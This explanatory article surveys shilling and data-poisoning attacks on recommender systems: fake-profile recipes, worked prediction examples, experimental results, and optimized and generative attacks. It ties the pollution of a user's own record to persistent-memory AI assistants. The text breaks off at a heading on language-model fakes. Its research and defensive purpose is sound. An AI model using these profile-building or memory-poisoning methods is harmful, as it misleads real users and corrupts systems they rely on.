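# What attacks on recommender systems teach about personalized AI assistants

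## How can a fake profile change what a recommender shows to real users?

A recommender system is software that picks the films, books, products or news stories a particular person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to search by hand. Online shops, streaming services and social networks all use them. Most recommenders work at least partly from what other people have chosen, and on most sites anyone can open an account and start choosing. An attacker can therefore open a batch of fake accounts and use them to rate, click or buy in a pattern that changes what the system recommends to real people. This is called a *shilling attack*, or profile injection. Computer scientists have studied these attacks, and defences against them, since the early 2000s. Their results are also relevant to AI assistants that remember their users, because these assistants also personalize themselves using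 a history that outsiders may be able to write to.

### From a table of ratings to a prediction

Most of the early attack research starts from a method that goes back to GroupLens, a system for filtering Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and servers predicted how much each reader would like the articles they hadn't read. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes this task as filling in the empty cells of a matrix that has a row for each person, a column for each item, and each known rating in its cell. Most cells are empty because nobody reads or watches everything. A person's row is their *profile*. In other systems, it may hold clicks, purchases or stated preferences instead of ratings.

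*Collaborative filtering* means predicting what a user will like from the recorded choices of other users. It assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again, and it doesn't need information about what an article covers or whether a film is good.

The user-user nearest-neighbour method turns this assumption into arithmetic. It begins by measuring how similar two people are, usually with the Pearson correlation. For users $u$ and $v$, with $r_{u,i}$ standing for the rating $u$ gave item $i$ and $\bar r_u$ for the average of $u$'s ratings,

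$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

where the sums run over the items that both have rated. The result is +1 for perfect agreement, −1 for perfect disagreement and about 0 for no relation. Subtracting each person's average matters because people use the scale differently. *Trust your neighbors* (2021), a survey of neighbourhood methods, has the example of a user called Diane who gives *Titanic* and *Forrest Gump* a 3 each. That looks neutral, but it is below Diane's own average, so it counts as mild dislike.

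Next the system chooses the neighbours: the $k$ most similar users who have rated the item in question. In a 2005 paper on attacks, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, set $k$ to 20 and threw out anyone with a similarity below 0.1. The prediction is then the user's own average, adjusted by how far the neighbours' ratings of the item lie above or below *their* averages, with more similar neighbours counting for more:

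$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v} \text{sim}(u,v)\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |\text{sim}(u,v)|}$$

### One prediction, before and after an attack

Suppose five people have rated four old films, and all but Ana have also rated a new romantic comedy. The last row shows a fake profile that does not exist yet.

| | *Alien* | *Jaws* | *Amélie* | *Grease* | New film | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
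| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Emma | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.14 |
| *Fake* | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |

To keep the sums short, each person's average covers only the four old films. Ana's average is 3, and Ana's ratings deviate from it by +2, +1, −1 and −2. Ben's average is 4, with deviations of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each film's two deviations and adding the products gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. Dividing 6 by the bottom of the fraction, √10 × √4 or 6.32, gives 0.95. The other similarities are calculated the same way.

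With two neighbours, the system picks Ben and Chloe. Ben rated the new film 2 points below Ben's average, and Chloe rated it 1 point below Chloe's. The prediction for Ana is

3 + (0.95 × −2 + 0.89 × −1) / (0.95 + 0.89) = 1.5

which seems right for someone who likes sharks and aliens. The plain average of the four ratings is 3.25, so the method has done something useful: it has set aside Dan and Emma, who liked the film but do not share Ana's tastes.

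Now the distributor of the new film opens one account, copies Ana's four ratings and gives the new film a 5. This account agrees with Ana perfectly, so it becomes the nearest neighbour and Chloe drops out. The new prediction is

3 + (1.00 × 2 + 0.95 × −2) / (1.00 + 0.95) = 3.1

One fake profile has roughly doubled the predicted rating, even though no real user has changed their opinion. A second copy would take Ben's place too and raise the prediction to 5, the top of the scale.

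Mobasher and colleagues give a similar example with a reader, Alice, and an attacker, Eve, who has a book to sell. When the system uses only Alice's nearest neighbour, Eve's fake profile raises Alice's predicted rating from 2 to 5. A single fake has less influence when the system uses more neighbours. If it is one of 20 equally similar neighbours, it contributes a twentieth of the adjustment. But an attacker can add more fakes. In another worked example, from *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005), the system uses Alice's three nearest neighbours, and two of them are Eve's fake profiles.

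A fake profile changes predictions only for the people it resembles. An account that gave five stars to everything would have no effect here, because its deviations would all be zero and it would correlate with nobody. The copy of Ana doesn't affect predictions for anyone with Dan's tastes either, because its similarity to them is −1 and the system ignores it. The distributor also knew all of Ana's ratings, which a real attacker seldom would.

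In 1994, Resnick and colleagues argued that readers had a reason to rate truthfully, since false ratings would spoil the predictions they themselves got later. That reason applies to readers who want good recommendations, but not to someone who opens an account only to promote a film and never looks at the recommendations it receives. GroupLens also accepted ratings under pseudonyms and treated them as just as useful as signed ones, which was sensible for privacy but also made it easy to invent readers. The correlation step copes well with odd raters. A reader who has the scale backwards, with 1 as the best mark, ends up negatively correlated with the others, and the formula can still use that reader's scores. But it cannot pick out an account whose ratings all look plausible but are false for one film.

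### The parts of a fake profile

Researchers divide the items in a fake profile into four groups. The notation below follows *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), though the division is much older.

| Part | Symbol | What the fake account does with it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target item | $i_t$ | Gives it the highest or the lowest rating | To move the item up or down |
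| Selected items | $I_S$ | Rates items picked for a reason, such as top marks for best-sellers | To match a large or a particular group of users |
| Filler items | $I_f$ | Rates other items in a way that imitates ordinary users | To look like, or become similar to, real users |
| Unrated items | $I_\phi$ | Leaves them blank | Real users leave most of a catalogue blank too |

In Ana's case, the four old films were selected items, chosen because she had rated them, and the fake profile had no filler. An attacker who knows nothing about individual users has to rely on filler instead, hoping it makes the profile slightly similar to many users' profiles.

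Choosing how much filler to use is difficult for the attacker. Two people who have rated only two or three of the same films can show a high correlation by chance, so working recommenders scale down similarities based on few shared ratings. That also weakens short fake profiles. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, avoided this problem by having their fake users rate every film in the system. This helps with similarity but makes the fakes easier to spot, because hardly any real person has seen every film. Lam and Riedl said they were not trying to escape detection. Gu and colleagues note that varying the filler from one fake profile to the next makes the group harder to spot.

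Most attacks are either *push* attacks, which try to raise the target item's standing, or *nuke* attacks, which try to lower it, typically because the item belongs to a competitor. The fake profiles are built the same way in both, except for the rating they give the target. Lam and Riedl add a third aim, general damage, which means making recommendations worse throughout the system until users stop trusting it. They point out that this might benefit a rival recommender. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same division and names individual vendors as the likely source of targeted attacks and competitors of the whole platform as the likely source of general ones.

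The usual measure of success is *prediction shift*, the average change that an attack causes in the predicted rating of the target item. If $p$ is the prediction before the attack and $p'$ the prediction after it, then for an item $i$ and a set of users $U$

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left(p'_{u,i}-p_{u,i}\right)$$

For Ana alone, the first fake profile caused a shift of about 1.6, but that may not be enough to get the new film recommended to her. With a predicted rating of 3.1, it would still rank below any film with a predicted 4. Lam and Riedl ask why anyone should care about a changed prediction for the 500th item on a list when the user reads only the first ten. Mobasher and colleagues therefore also measure the *hit ratio*, which is how often the pushed item appears in the top $N$ recommendations. If the shift is large but the hit ratio is small, the attack has changed predictions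 without often putting the item in the lists users see.

### Other ways of using the same table

Two other families of collaborative filtering appear throughout the attack literature. Item-item filtering finds the films whose ratings across all users are most like the new film's, then predicts Ana's rating of the new film from her ratings of those films. Matrix factorization learns a short list of numbers for every user and every item. To estimate a rating, it multiplies the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It chooses the numbers so that these sums come close to the known ratings, then uses the same calculation to predict the missing ones.

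Fake profiles can affect all of these methods, since the fake rows sit in the same table as the real ones, but the same fakes do not work equally well against each method. Burke and colleagues explain why item-item filtering is harder to attack. An attacker writes all of a fake user's profile, but can only add ratings to an item's profile, which is a column of ratings supplied mostly by real people. In their example, profiles that copied real readers' tastes did not help the pushed book at all under item-item filtering. Eve had to write different profiles that gave top marks to both the pushed book and Alice's favourite, and varied the marks for books Alice disliked. Five such profiles raised the similarity between the two books from −0.78 to 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. The choice of algorithm therefore changes what an attacker needs to know and write, which gives some protection unless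 the attacker knows which algorithm is running.

### Adding to the crowd, or writing in the victim's own history

An *assistant* here is an AI system built on a language model that answers and acts for a particular user. An assistant with *persistent memory* stores information about that user, such as a nut allergy or a preferred airline, and retrieves it in later conversations. This stored information is a profile, like Ana's row of ratings, though it consists mostly of sentences.

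Ana's prediction depended on two things: the other people's rows and Ana's own. The fake profile changed the first. Suppose that the attacker opens no accounts at all, but finds a way to swap two entries in Ana's row, so that *Alien* now has a 1 and *Grease* a 5. Ben and Chloe become negatively correlated with Ana. The nearest neighbours are now Emma, at 0.71, and Dan, at 0.60, both of whom are real people who honestly enjoyed the new film. The prediction becomes

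3 + (0.71 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 2) / (0.71 + 0.60) = 4.2

Two false entries in Ana's own record changed her recommendations more than a whole fake user did. However, they affected only Ana, whereas a fake user affects everyone it resembles, and the attacker needed some way into her record.

Researchers call the second route *profile pollution*. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) distinguishes it from data poisoning, the broader modern name for attacks that inject fake users. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) also distinguishes the two by timing. Fake users corrupt the data a recommender learns from at training time, while pollution changes the data a trained recommender receives about one person at testing time. This distinction is less clear for the nearest-neighbour method, which has no separate training stage and consults the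 whole table for every prediction. The terms can also be confusing, because *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) uses "profile injection" for one kind of pollution, while in the shilling literature the phrase means adding fake users.

Much of the classic work considers only the first route. Lam and Riedl explicitly limit their attacker to adding new users and those users' ratings. They mention password cracking and system hacking as possible but leave them out of scope. That was a reasonable limit for a study of film ratings in 2004. However, a defence designed against their attacker can look for fake accounts, and the second attack on Ana doesn't use any.

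## How few fake profiles does an attack need?

The distributor needed only one account to fool Ana's recommender, but the distributor knew every rating she had given. An attacker who wants to reach thousands of strangers doesn't have that knowledge and has to write profiles that resemble many people at once. Between 2002 and 2007, researchers worked out simple rules for writing such profiles, and 25 of these profiles could be enough on a site with thousands of users.

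The number of fake profiles matters because creating accounts is the part of an attack that takes the most effort. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, points out that software can easily fill in ratings, while a site can require a human to complete each registration. Mobasher and colleagues add the effort of finding out how real users rate, which much of the early work tries to reduce.

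### What the attacker has to know

The first studies assumed an attacker who knew a great deal. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), in *Promoting Recommendations*, began this research with attacks on user-user filtering. O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative Recommendation*, then divided robustness into accuracy, which is how well the system still predicts when some ratings are false, and stability, which is how little its predictions change. To prove that user-user filtering was unstable, they copied whole profiles out of the real database and added a high rating for the item being promoted, which hardly any outsider could do. But O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could still succeed when the attacker knew little about how people rated.

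Five simple methods for building fake profiles date from this period. In the first four, which are mainly push attacks, the fake profile gives the target item the highest rating. The fifth, love/hate, is a nuke attack and gives it the lowest.

| Attack | The rest of the fake profile | What the attacker must know | What it works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random items, with marks scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average | User-user, but less well than the average attack |
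| Average | Random items, each with a mark close to that item's own average | The average of every item it rates | User-user strongly, item-item much less |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few best-sellers, and random filler | Which items are best-sellers | User-user, almost as well as the average attack |
| Segment | Top marks for a few items that one group loves, lowest marks for the filler | What that group loves | Both, within that group |
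| Love/hate | Random items, all with top marks | Nothing | User-user |

The knowledge an attacker needs is often easy to get. MovieLens, the GroupLens researchers' film recommender, shows users each film's average rating, and so does the Internet Movie Database. Mobasher and colleagues found that the average attack worked just as well on user-user filtering when each fake profile rated only a small subset of the films, so the attacker needs far fewer averages. The bandwagon attack doesn't need any averages. It uses a handful of best-sellers, which anyone can look up and which appear in a large share of all profiles because popularity is so uneven.

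Williams reports that love/hate was among the most effective nuke attacks on user-user filtering. A profile that gives everything the same mark correlates with nobody, but a single low mark changes that. Suppose a fake gives 50 films a 5 and the target a 1. Its average is then 4.92, so each of the 50 films sits 0.08 above the average and the target sits 3.92 below it. The small positive deviations are enough to produce a positive correlation with anyone who, on balance, liked the films they share with the fake. The large negative deviation then pulls down the target's predicted rating. A fake from the average attack, with marks centred on 3.6, would pull it down less, because the target would be only about 2.5 below that fake's average.

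### Twenty-five bots among 7,463 users

Lam and Riedl ran the study that most later work refers to. They used 999,799 MovieLens ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 7,463 users on 3,404 films. They picked 22 target films, ranging from one with no ratings to one with 2,654, and from widely disliked films to favourites. They then added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, which they called bots. A RandomBot drew its ratings for the other films from a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, roughly matching the distribution of real ratings. An AverageBot centred each rating on that film's average instead. Both kinds gave all 22 targets a 5 in a push attack or a 1 in a nuke attack. Lam and Riedl tested every combination of two algorithms, two kinds of bot, two aims and three attack sizes, for a total of 24 experiments.

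Lam and Riedl measured each attack in several ways, including prediction shift, the change in a film's predicted rating. A rise from 2 to 3 counts the same as a rise from 4 to 5, though only the second is likely to get a film recommended. So they also counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40 and averaged this over all users. When films tied for the last places on a list, they counted the target's chance of getting in, so a film tied with two others for two places added two thirds. They chose 40 because half of the recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

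The push attacks gave these results:

| Bots | Shift, user-user | Change in top-40 appearances, user-user | Shift, item-item | Change in top-40 appearances, item-item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random | 0.50 | +711% | 0.03 | +150% |
| 50 random | 0.67 | +1,190% | 0.05 | +171% |
| 100 random | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.07 | +229% |
| 25 average | 1.03 | +1,286% | 0.36 | +158% |
| 50 average | 1.19 | +1,674% | 0.43 | +154% |
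| 100 average | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.47 | +117% |

Under user-user filtering, 25 AverageBots, a third of one percent of the user base, raised the predictions by about a point. Before the attack, a user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films, so a rise of 1,918% means about 11.5 of the 22. Under item-item filtering, the average started at 0.24, and even the largest rise, 229%, left it below one.

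Each additional bot had less effect. Four times as many AverageBots moved the predictions only a quarter further. Increasing the number of RandomBots made more difference, probably because a random profile resembles a given user only by chance, so more bots produce more matches.

The attack used few accounts but added many ratings. A typical real user in this data set had rated about 134 films, while each bot rated all 3,404, so a hundred bots added about 340,000 ratings to the million genuine ones. Rating every film also helped the bots avoid a penalty for having few films in common with a user. When two people shared fewer than 50 films, Lam and Riedl's user-user algorithm multiplied their similarity by $n/50$, where $n$ was the number of shared films. A real neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 over 15 shared films therefore had an adjusted similarity of 0.27. A bot shared every film the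 user had rated, so its similarity to anyone with 50 or more ratings was not reduced, and a correlation of 0.3 was enough to rank it above that neighbour.

The nuke attacks had less consistent results. A hundred AverageBots cut the target films' top-40 appearances by 75% under user-user filtering and by 71% under item-item filtering. But under item-item filtering, RandomBots meant to lower films' predicted ratings slightly raised them, and a hundred of these bots made the films appear more than four times as often. Lam and Riedl weren't sure why, but in small examples they had seen an attack on one user have the opposite effect on others.

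### Why the operator's accuracy figure hardly moved

Operators usually judge a recommender by its mean absolute error. They hide some known ratings, have the system predict them, and average the size of the errors. Lam and Riedl calculated this before and after every attack. The largest increase was 0.023 of a point, in an attack that lowered predictions for the targeted items by almost a whole point.

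The overall error changes so little mainly because the 22 target films had only about 10,000 genuine ratings between them, or 1% of the total. If every prediction for those films became 1.3 points worse, the overall error would rise by 1% of 1.3, which is 0.013. The eleven least popular targets had only 314 ratings between them, so even if an attacker moved every prediction for those films from one end of the scale to the other, the overall error would rise by about 0.001. The overall error can't reflect an attack on a film that nobody has rated, because there is no genuine rating to compare the prediction with.

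In the terms O'Mahony and colleagues used in 2004, accuracy held up while stability collapsed. A test of robustness therefore has to measure the effect on the attacked items themselves, because an attack on one film can succeed completely while average accuracy over the whole catalogue stays high.

Lam and Riedl had expected that the usual accuracy measures would not alert an operator to an attack, but concluded that their evidence could neither support nor reject this. Some of the increases, though small, were about as large as the differences that researchers call significant when comparing two algorithms. A sharp jump might reveal a clumsy attack. Users were unlikely to help much in detecting an attack, since MovieLens showed its predictions only in half-point steps.

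### Which films are easiest to push

Obscure films are easier to push, at least under user-user filtering. When Lam and Riedl compared the 22 targets after a push by 100 AverageBots, a film's number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how much its top-40 appearances changed. They found no such relation under item-item filtering. The spread of a film's ratings made no difference under either algorithm, although they had expected films that divide opinion to be easier to move.

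One possible reason is that the algorithm picks neighbours only from accounts that have rated the film. For a target film with 17 genuine ratings, 25 bots that rate it make up 60% of the accounts the system can draw on, however many users the site has. The danger to such a film therefore depends more on the number of fakes relative to its genuine raters than on the share of fakes among all users.

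It may also explain a result that surprised Lam and Riedl. A reviewer had suggested that their system was easy to attack because it used only 20 neighbours, so a few bots could crowd out the real ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours and found very small differences, with the larger neighbourhood slightly easier to attack. Half of the targets had fewer than 100 genuine ratings, so a neighbourhood of 500 had room for every real rater of those films and every bot.

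New items start with no ratings, and they are the items sellers most want to promote. Lam and Riedl advised operators to begin a new item's record with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. Their other main advice was to prefer item-item filtering.

### The horror fans

That second piece of advice lasted about a year. Burke and colleagues explain that random and average attacks do badly against item-item filtering because they add much the same ratings to every item's column. An AverageBot gives the target a 5 and everything else a middling rating, which doesn't make the target look like any particular film. Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to make the target look like particular films.

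Suppose a fake profile gives 5s to the target and three horror films, including *Jaws*, and 1s to 50 other films. Its average is 1.3, so its ratings for the target and the horror films are each 3.7 above average. The item-item method under attack compares two films by multiplying each user's deviations from their own average for the pair, then adding up the products. This fake adds 3.7 × 3.7, or about 13.7, to the similarity between the target and *Jaws*. A real fan with an average of 3.6 who gives both films a 5 adds 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2, so one fake counts for as much as seven real fans. The 1s lower the fake's average and make the target look unlike films outside the genre. The formula then scales the total by the size of each film's deviations, but when a film has few genuine ratings, most of those deviations also come from the fakes.

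The algorithm then works as designed. The films most similar to the target are now *Jaws* and *Alien*, and a horror fan has rated both highly, so the algorithm predicts a high rating for the target too.

Mobasher and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens data set with 943 users and 1,682 films. Their segment consisted of people who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*, which were chosen from public lists of popular horror films. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) reports that on the same data, an attack of 1%, or about ten fake profiles, raised the target's predicted rating among the horror fans by about 0.6 under item-item filtering and by more under user-user filtering. A shift of 1.4 would take an average film to the top of the scale.

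The segment doesn't have to be narrow. Mobasher and colleagues repeated the attack on people who had liked only one or two of the five films. The effect was weaker than on the keenest fans, but still strong on people who had liked two. A segment built around Harrison Ford's films gave similar results.

This is also the attack a seller would most likely want. Williams notes that a children's fantasy author gains little from having the book recommended to people who buy motorcycle repair manuals, and that odd recommendations lead to complaints that could expose the attack. By 2007, Mobasher and colleagues had concluded in *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems* that both user-user and item-item filtering were highly vulnerable to particular attacks. Item-item filtering was still less affected by most of them, so Lam and Riedl's advice wasn't wrong, but they had based it on two attacks that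 did not suit item-item filtering.

The horror experiment shows a second way an average can mislead. Williams and colleagues found the segment attack's effect on item-item filtering unremarkable when they averaged it over all users. An operator who tracked the right film but averaged its predictions over everyone could still have missed the effect on the users the attacker was targeting. Operators don't know in advance which film or group an attacker will choose, so they have to simulate many attacks. Williams and colleagues did this by attacking each of 50 films separately.

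## How much more can an optimized or AI-written attack do?

The segment attack worked because its designers understood item-item filtering and wrote ratings that exploited it. From about 2016, researchers increasingly automated this design work by specifying the attacker's goal and having a program search for fake ratings that would achieve it. Later they used generative models, and then language models, to write the fakes. These attacks beat attacks built from simple rules in most published tests, but the margin varies enormously, and some tests found no advantage.

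### One problem inside another

What a recommender learns depends on every rating in its table, real or fake. To find the best fakes, an attacker therefore has to solve one problem (which ratings to inject) that contains another (what the recommender will learn from them). Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write the two levels as

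$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\Big(\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(X,R_\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\hat X,\hat R_\theta)\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the table of real users' choices and $\hat X$ holds the fake rows. The symbol $\theta$ stands for everything the recommender learns, such as the lists of numbers in matrix factorization. $R_\theta$ and $\hat R_\theta$ are its predictions for real and fake users. $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ measures how badly those predictions fit the recorded choices, so the second half of the formula is ordinary training on real and fake rows together, and $\theta^*$ is the outcome. $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far that outcome is from what the attacker wants. To push item $k$, Tang and colleagues use

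$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_u \log\frac{\exp(r_{uk})}{\sum_i \exp(r_{ui})}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the predicted score of item $i$ for real user $u$. The fraction is close to 1 when the target's score is far above every other item's and close to 0 when it is far below, so the loss falls as the target climbs real users' rankings.

Trying every possible set of fakes is hopeless. With 131 fake users and 14,000 items that each of them may or may not click, there are about 1.8 million yes-or-no choices to make. The attacker improves the fakes gradually instead:

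1. Start with some fake rows.
2. Train a private copy of a recommender on the real and fake data.
3. Calculate how a small change to each fake entry would alter $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$.
4. Change the entries in the direction that lowers it, and round them to values the site accepts.
5. Return to step 2.

The private copy is a *surrogate*. The attacker hopes that fakes which work on the surrogate will also work on the real system.

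### What one fake can do to matrix factorization

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. They defend this as a worst case, since an insider could leak the details. The attacker can add a limited number of fake users, each rating a limited number of items, to push an item, nuke an item, damage predictions generally or combine these goals. In one combination, the attacker is penalized for general damage and so looks for fake users that push an item while changing other predictions as little as possible. This attacker can deliberately try to keep the overall error nearly unchanged, which happened by accident in Lam and Riedl's attacks.

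Step 3 is the hard one, because it requires knowing how training will respond to a fake rating. Li and colleagues worked this out from the equations that hold once training has finished. If every user and every item had only one number instead of a list, the equation for an item would be

$$v=\frac{\sum r\,u}{\lambda+\sum u^2}$$

where $v$ is the item's number, $u$ is a rater's number, $r$ is that rater's rating on a scale from −2 to 2, and $\lambda$ is a constant that stops the numbers growing too large. The sums run over everyone who rated the item, real or fake. The predicted rating for any user is $u\times v$.

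Suppose two real users, each with $u=1$, have rated a new film −1, and $\lambda=1$. Then the film's number $v$ is −2/3, or about −0.67, which is also the predicted rating for anyone with $u=1$. If one fake account with $u=2$ gives the film +2, $v$ becomes (−2 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 4), or about 0.29, and the prediction changes from dislike to mild approval.

The same formula, with users and items swapped, determines the fake account's own number, $u$, from its filler ratings. An account that gives +2 to four films, each with $v=0.5$, has $u=2$. If the fake account had used less suitable filler and had $u=0.5$, it would have raised the new film only to −0.31. Much of the optimization consists of finding filler that gives each fake account more influence.

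If 100 such users had disliked the film instead of two, the stronger fake would have moved it only from −0.99 to −0.91. An attack with a single injected user is therefore plausible against an item with hardly any ratings, but the attacker needs many accounts to move an item with many ratings, no matter how good the filler is.

Li and colleagues tested their attack on a MovieLens data set with 20 million ratings from 138,000 users. It did more damage than fakes that gave random ratings to random films, but this is a weak comparison because such fakes are cruder than the random attack. In the first version, each fake also rated randomly chosen films, and a standard statistical test could distinguish these fakes from real users. A second version favored fakes that resembled ordinary users. The test then found no significant difference, and the attack was only slightly less effective.

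### What "580 times" means

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, by Fang, Yang and colleagues, reports the largest effect in this literature. The system under attack simulates a random walk from a user to an item that user has rated, then to another user who rated the same item, and so on, with a fixed chance of jumping back to the start at every step. It recommends the items where the walk spends the most time.

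Fang and colleagues built their fake users one at a time, choosing each to draw more real users' walks towards the target. Each fake user gave the target the highest rating and rated ten other items. Those ten ratings followed the average attack, so the optimization decided only which ten items to rate.

The table shows the share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target when the number of fake users was 1% of the number of real users. "Unpopular" targets had at most five ratings.

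| Data, recommender and targets | No attack | Random attack | Optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon video, graph-based, unpopular | 0.01% | 3.17% | 5.76% |
| Amazon video, graph-based, any item | 0.19% | 3.77% | 6.25% |
| MovieLens, graph-based, unpopular | 0% | 0% | 0.42% |
| MovieLens, graph-based, any item | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Amazon video, matrix factorization, any item | 0.01% | 41.42% | 41.58% |
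| MovieLens, matrix factorization, any item | 1.04% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

Most of the 580-fold gain in the first row has little to do with optimization. The random attack, which dates from 2004, achieved more than a 300-fold gain on the same items. The video site had 5,073 users, so 1% is about 51 fake users, and these gave each target at least ten times as many ratings as it had before. On the denser MovieLens data, only the optimized attack got an unpopular film into anyone's top ten, and it did so for just four of the 943 users (0.42%).

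The last two rows test whether the attack depends on knowing the algorithm. When Fang and colleagues optimized their fakes against the graph-based system and injected them into matrix factorization, the fakes did no better than the random attack. They still worked extremely well on the video data, where the average item had fewer than five ratings and any 51 new ones could dominate what the system learned about it. Not knowing the algorithm's exact settings mattered less. When the victim was graph-based but used a different chance of jumping back, the optimized attack lost some of its effect but still beat the simple ones.

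### The missing half of the gradient

Tang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks had also been weaker than they could be, because of a mistake in step 3. A fake entry can affect the attacker's loss in two ways:

$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X}+\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

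The first term is the direct effect, with everything the recommender has learned held fixed. The second is the effect through training, where the fake entry changes what the recommender learns and so changes its predictions for real users. When matrix factorization learns by gradient descent, the first term is zero because the predictions depend only on the learned numbers, so the whole effect is in the second. Li and colleagues estimated how the learned numbers respond to a fake rating, although they held the users' numbers fixed while working out the items' response, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues therefore overstate when they say that all previous attacks ignored the second term.

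Calculating the second term exactly requires storing every step of the surrogate's training and working backwards through all of them. On a small artificial data set with 900 real and 100 fake users, the full calculation put the target in the top ten for 57% of real users. Working back through only the last 5% of the steps took far less computing and put it in the top ten for 37%. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, notes that the computing required remains a drawback of two-level methods even with shortcuts.

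Tang and colleagues then tried the harder case, in which the attacker has the data but doesn't know the victim's algorithm. They used check-ins by about 13,100 users of Gowalla, a location-sharing network, and added 131 fakes optimized against matrix factorization. Each attack promoted five places at once. These are the shares of real users who had at least one of the five in their top 50, for some of the victims they tested:

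| Victim | Most popular 5% of places, before → after | Least popular half, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 10.1% → 14.1% | 0.05% → 1.83% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% → 12.5% | 0.18% → 1.75% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9.6% → 16.8% | 0.25% → 1.14% |
| Item-item filtering | 15.0% → 25.5% | 0.69% → 1.94% |

So the surrogate doesn't have to match the victim. Item-item filtering works quite differently from matrix factorization, yet its recommendations for popular places changed the most. But the choice of surrogate still mattered. Fakes built on other surrogates did much worse against item-item filtering, while those built on an autoencoder did especially well against the variational autoencoder, perhaps because the two have a similar structure. With the autoencoder surrogate, adding the second term of the gradient mostly didn't improve attacks on unfamiliar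 victims. An attacker who can't see the victim's algorithm can't be sure which surrogate to pick.

The table also shows how one study can report a 580-fold gain on unpopular items while another describes such items as harder to promote. Under matrix factorization, the attack multiplied the reach of unpopular places by 37 and that of popular places by only 1.4. But the share of users reached rose by 3.9 percentage points for popular places and only 1.8 for unpopular ones. The percentage-point gain should matter more to a seller who is paid per customer.

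### Generated profiles, and learning by trial and error

Optimizing every fake rating directly can produce profiles that no real person would have. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents AUSH, an attack that uses real users' profiles as templates. It keeps some of the ratings in each template as filler, and a neural network generates ratings for the selected items. A second network learns to distinguish the resulting profiles from genuine ones, and both networks improve by being trained against each other. The fake profiles vary because they come from different templates. An extra term in the training objective lets the attacker target a particular group, such as people who like a competitor's products.

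Newer generators follow the same idea. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a fake user in small steps. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) generates fake users for recommenders that use information besides ratings.

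An attacker who uses reinforcement learning doesn't need a surrogate model or any knowledge of how the recommender works internally. The attacker injects some fake profiles, checks whether the target item has risen in the recommendations, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that worked. This requires repeated feedback from the live system, which Gu and colleagues say attackers rarely have.

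*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these methods are roughly equal in strength. In a matrix-factorization recommender trained on a small MovieLens data set, an unpopular film appeared in 0.18% of users' top tens before any attack. The bandwagon attack raised this to 0.62%, AUSH to 1.06%, Li and colleagues' gradient method to 1.15%, and PoisonRec, a reinforcement-learning attack from 2020, to 1.34%. Across ten such pairings of data set and recommender, PoisonRec beat the gradient method in four and lost in six.

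### Language models as fake customers

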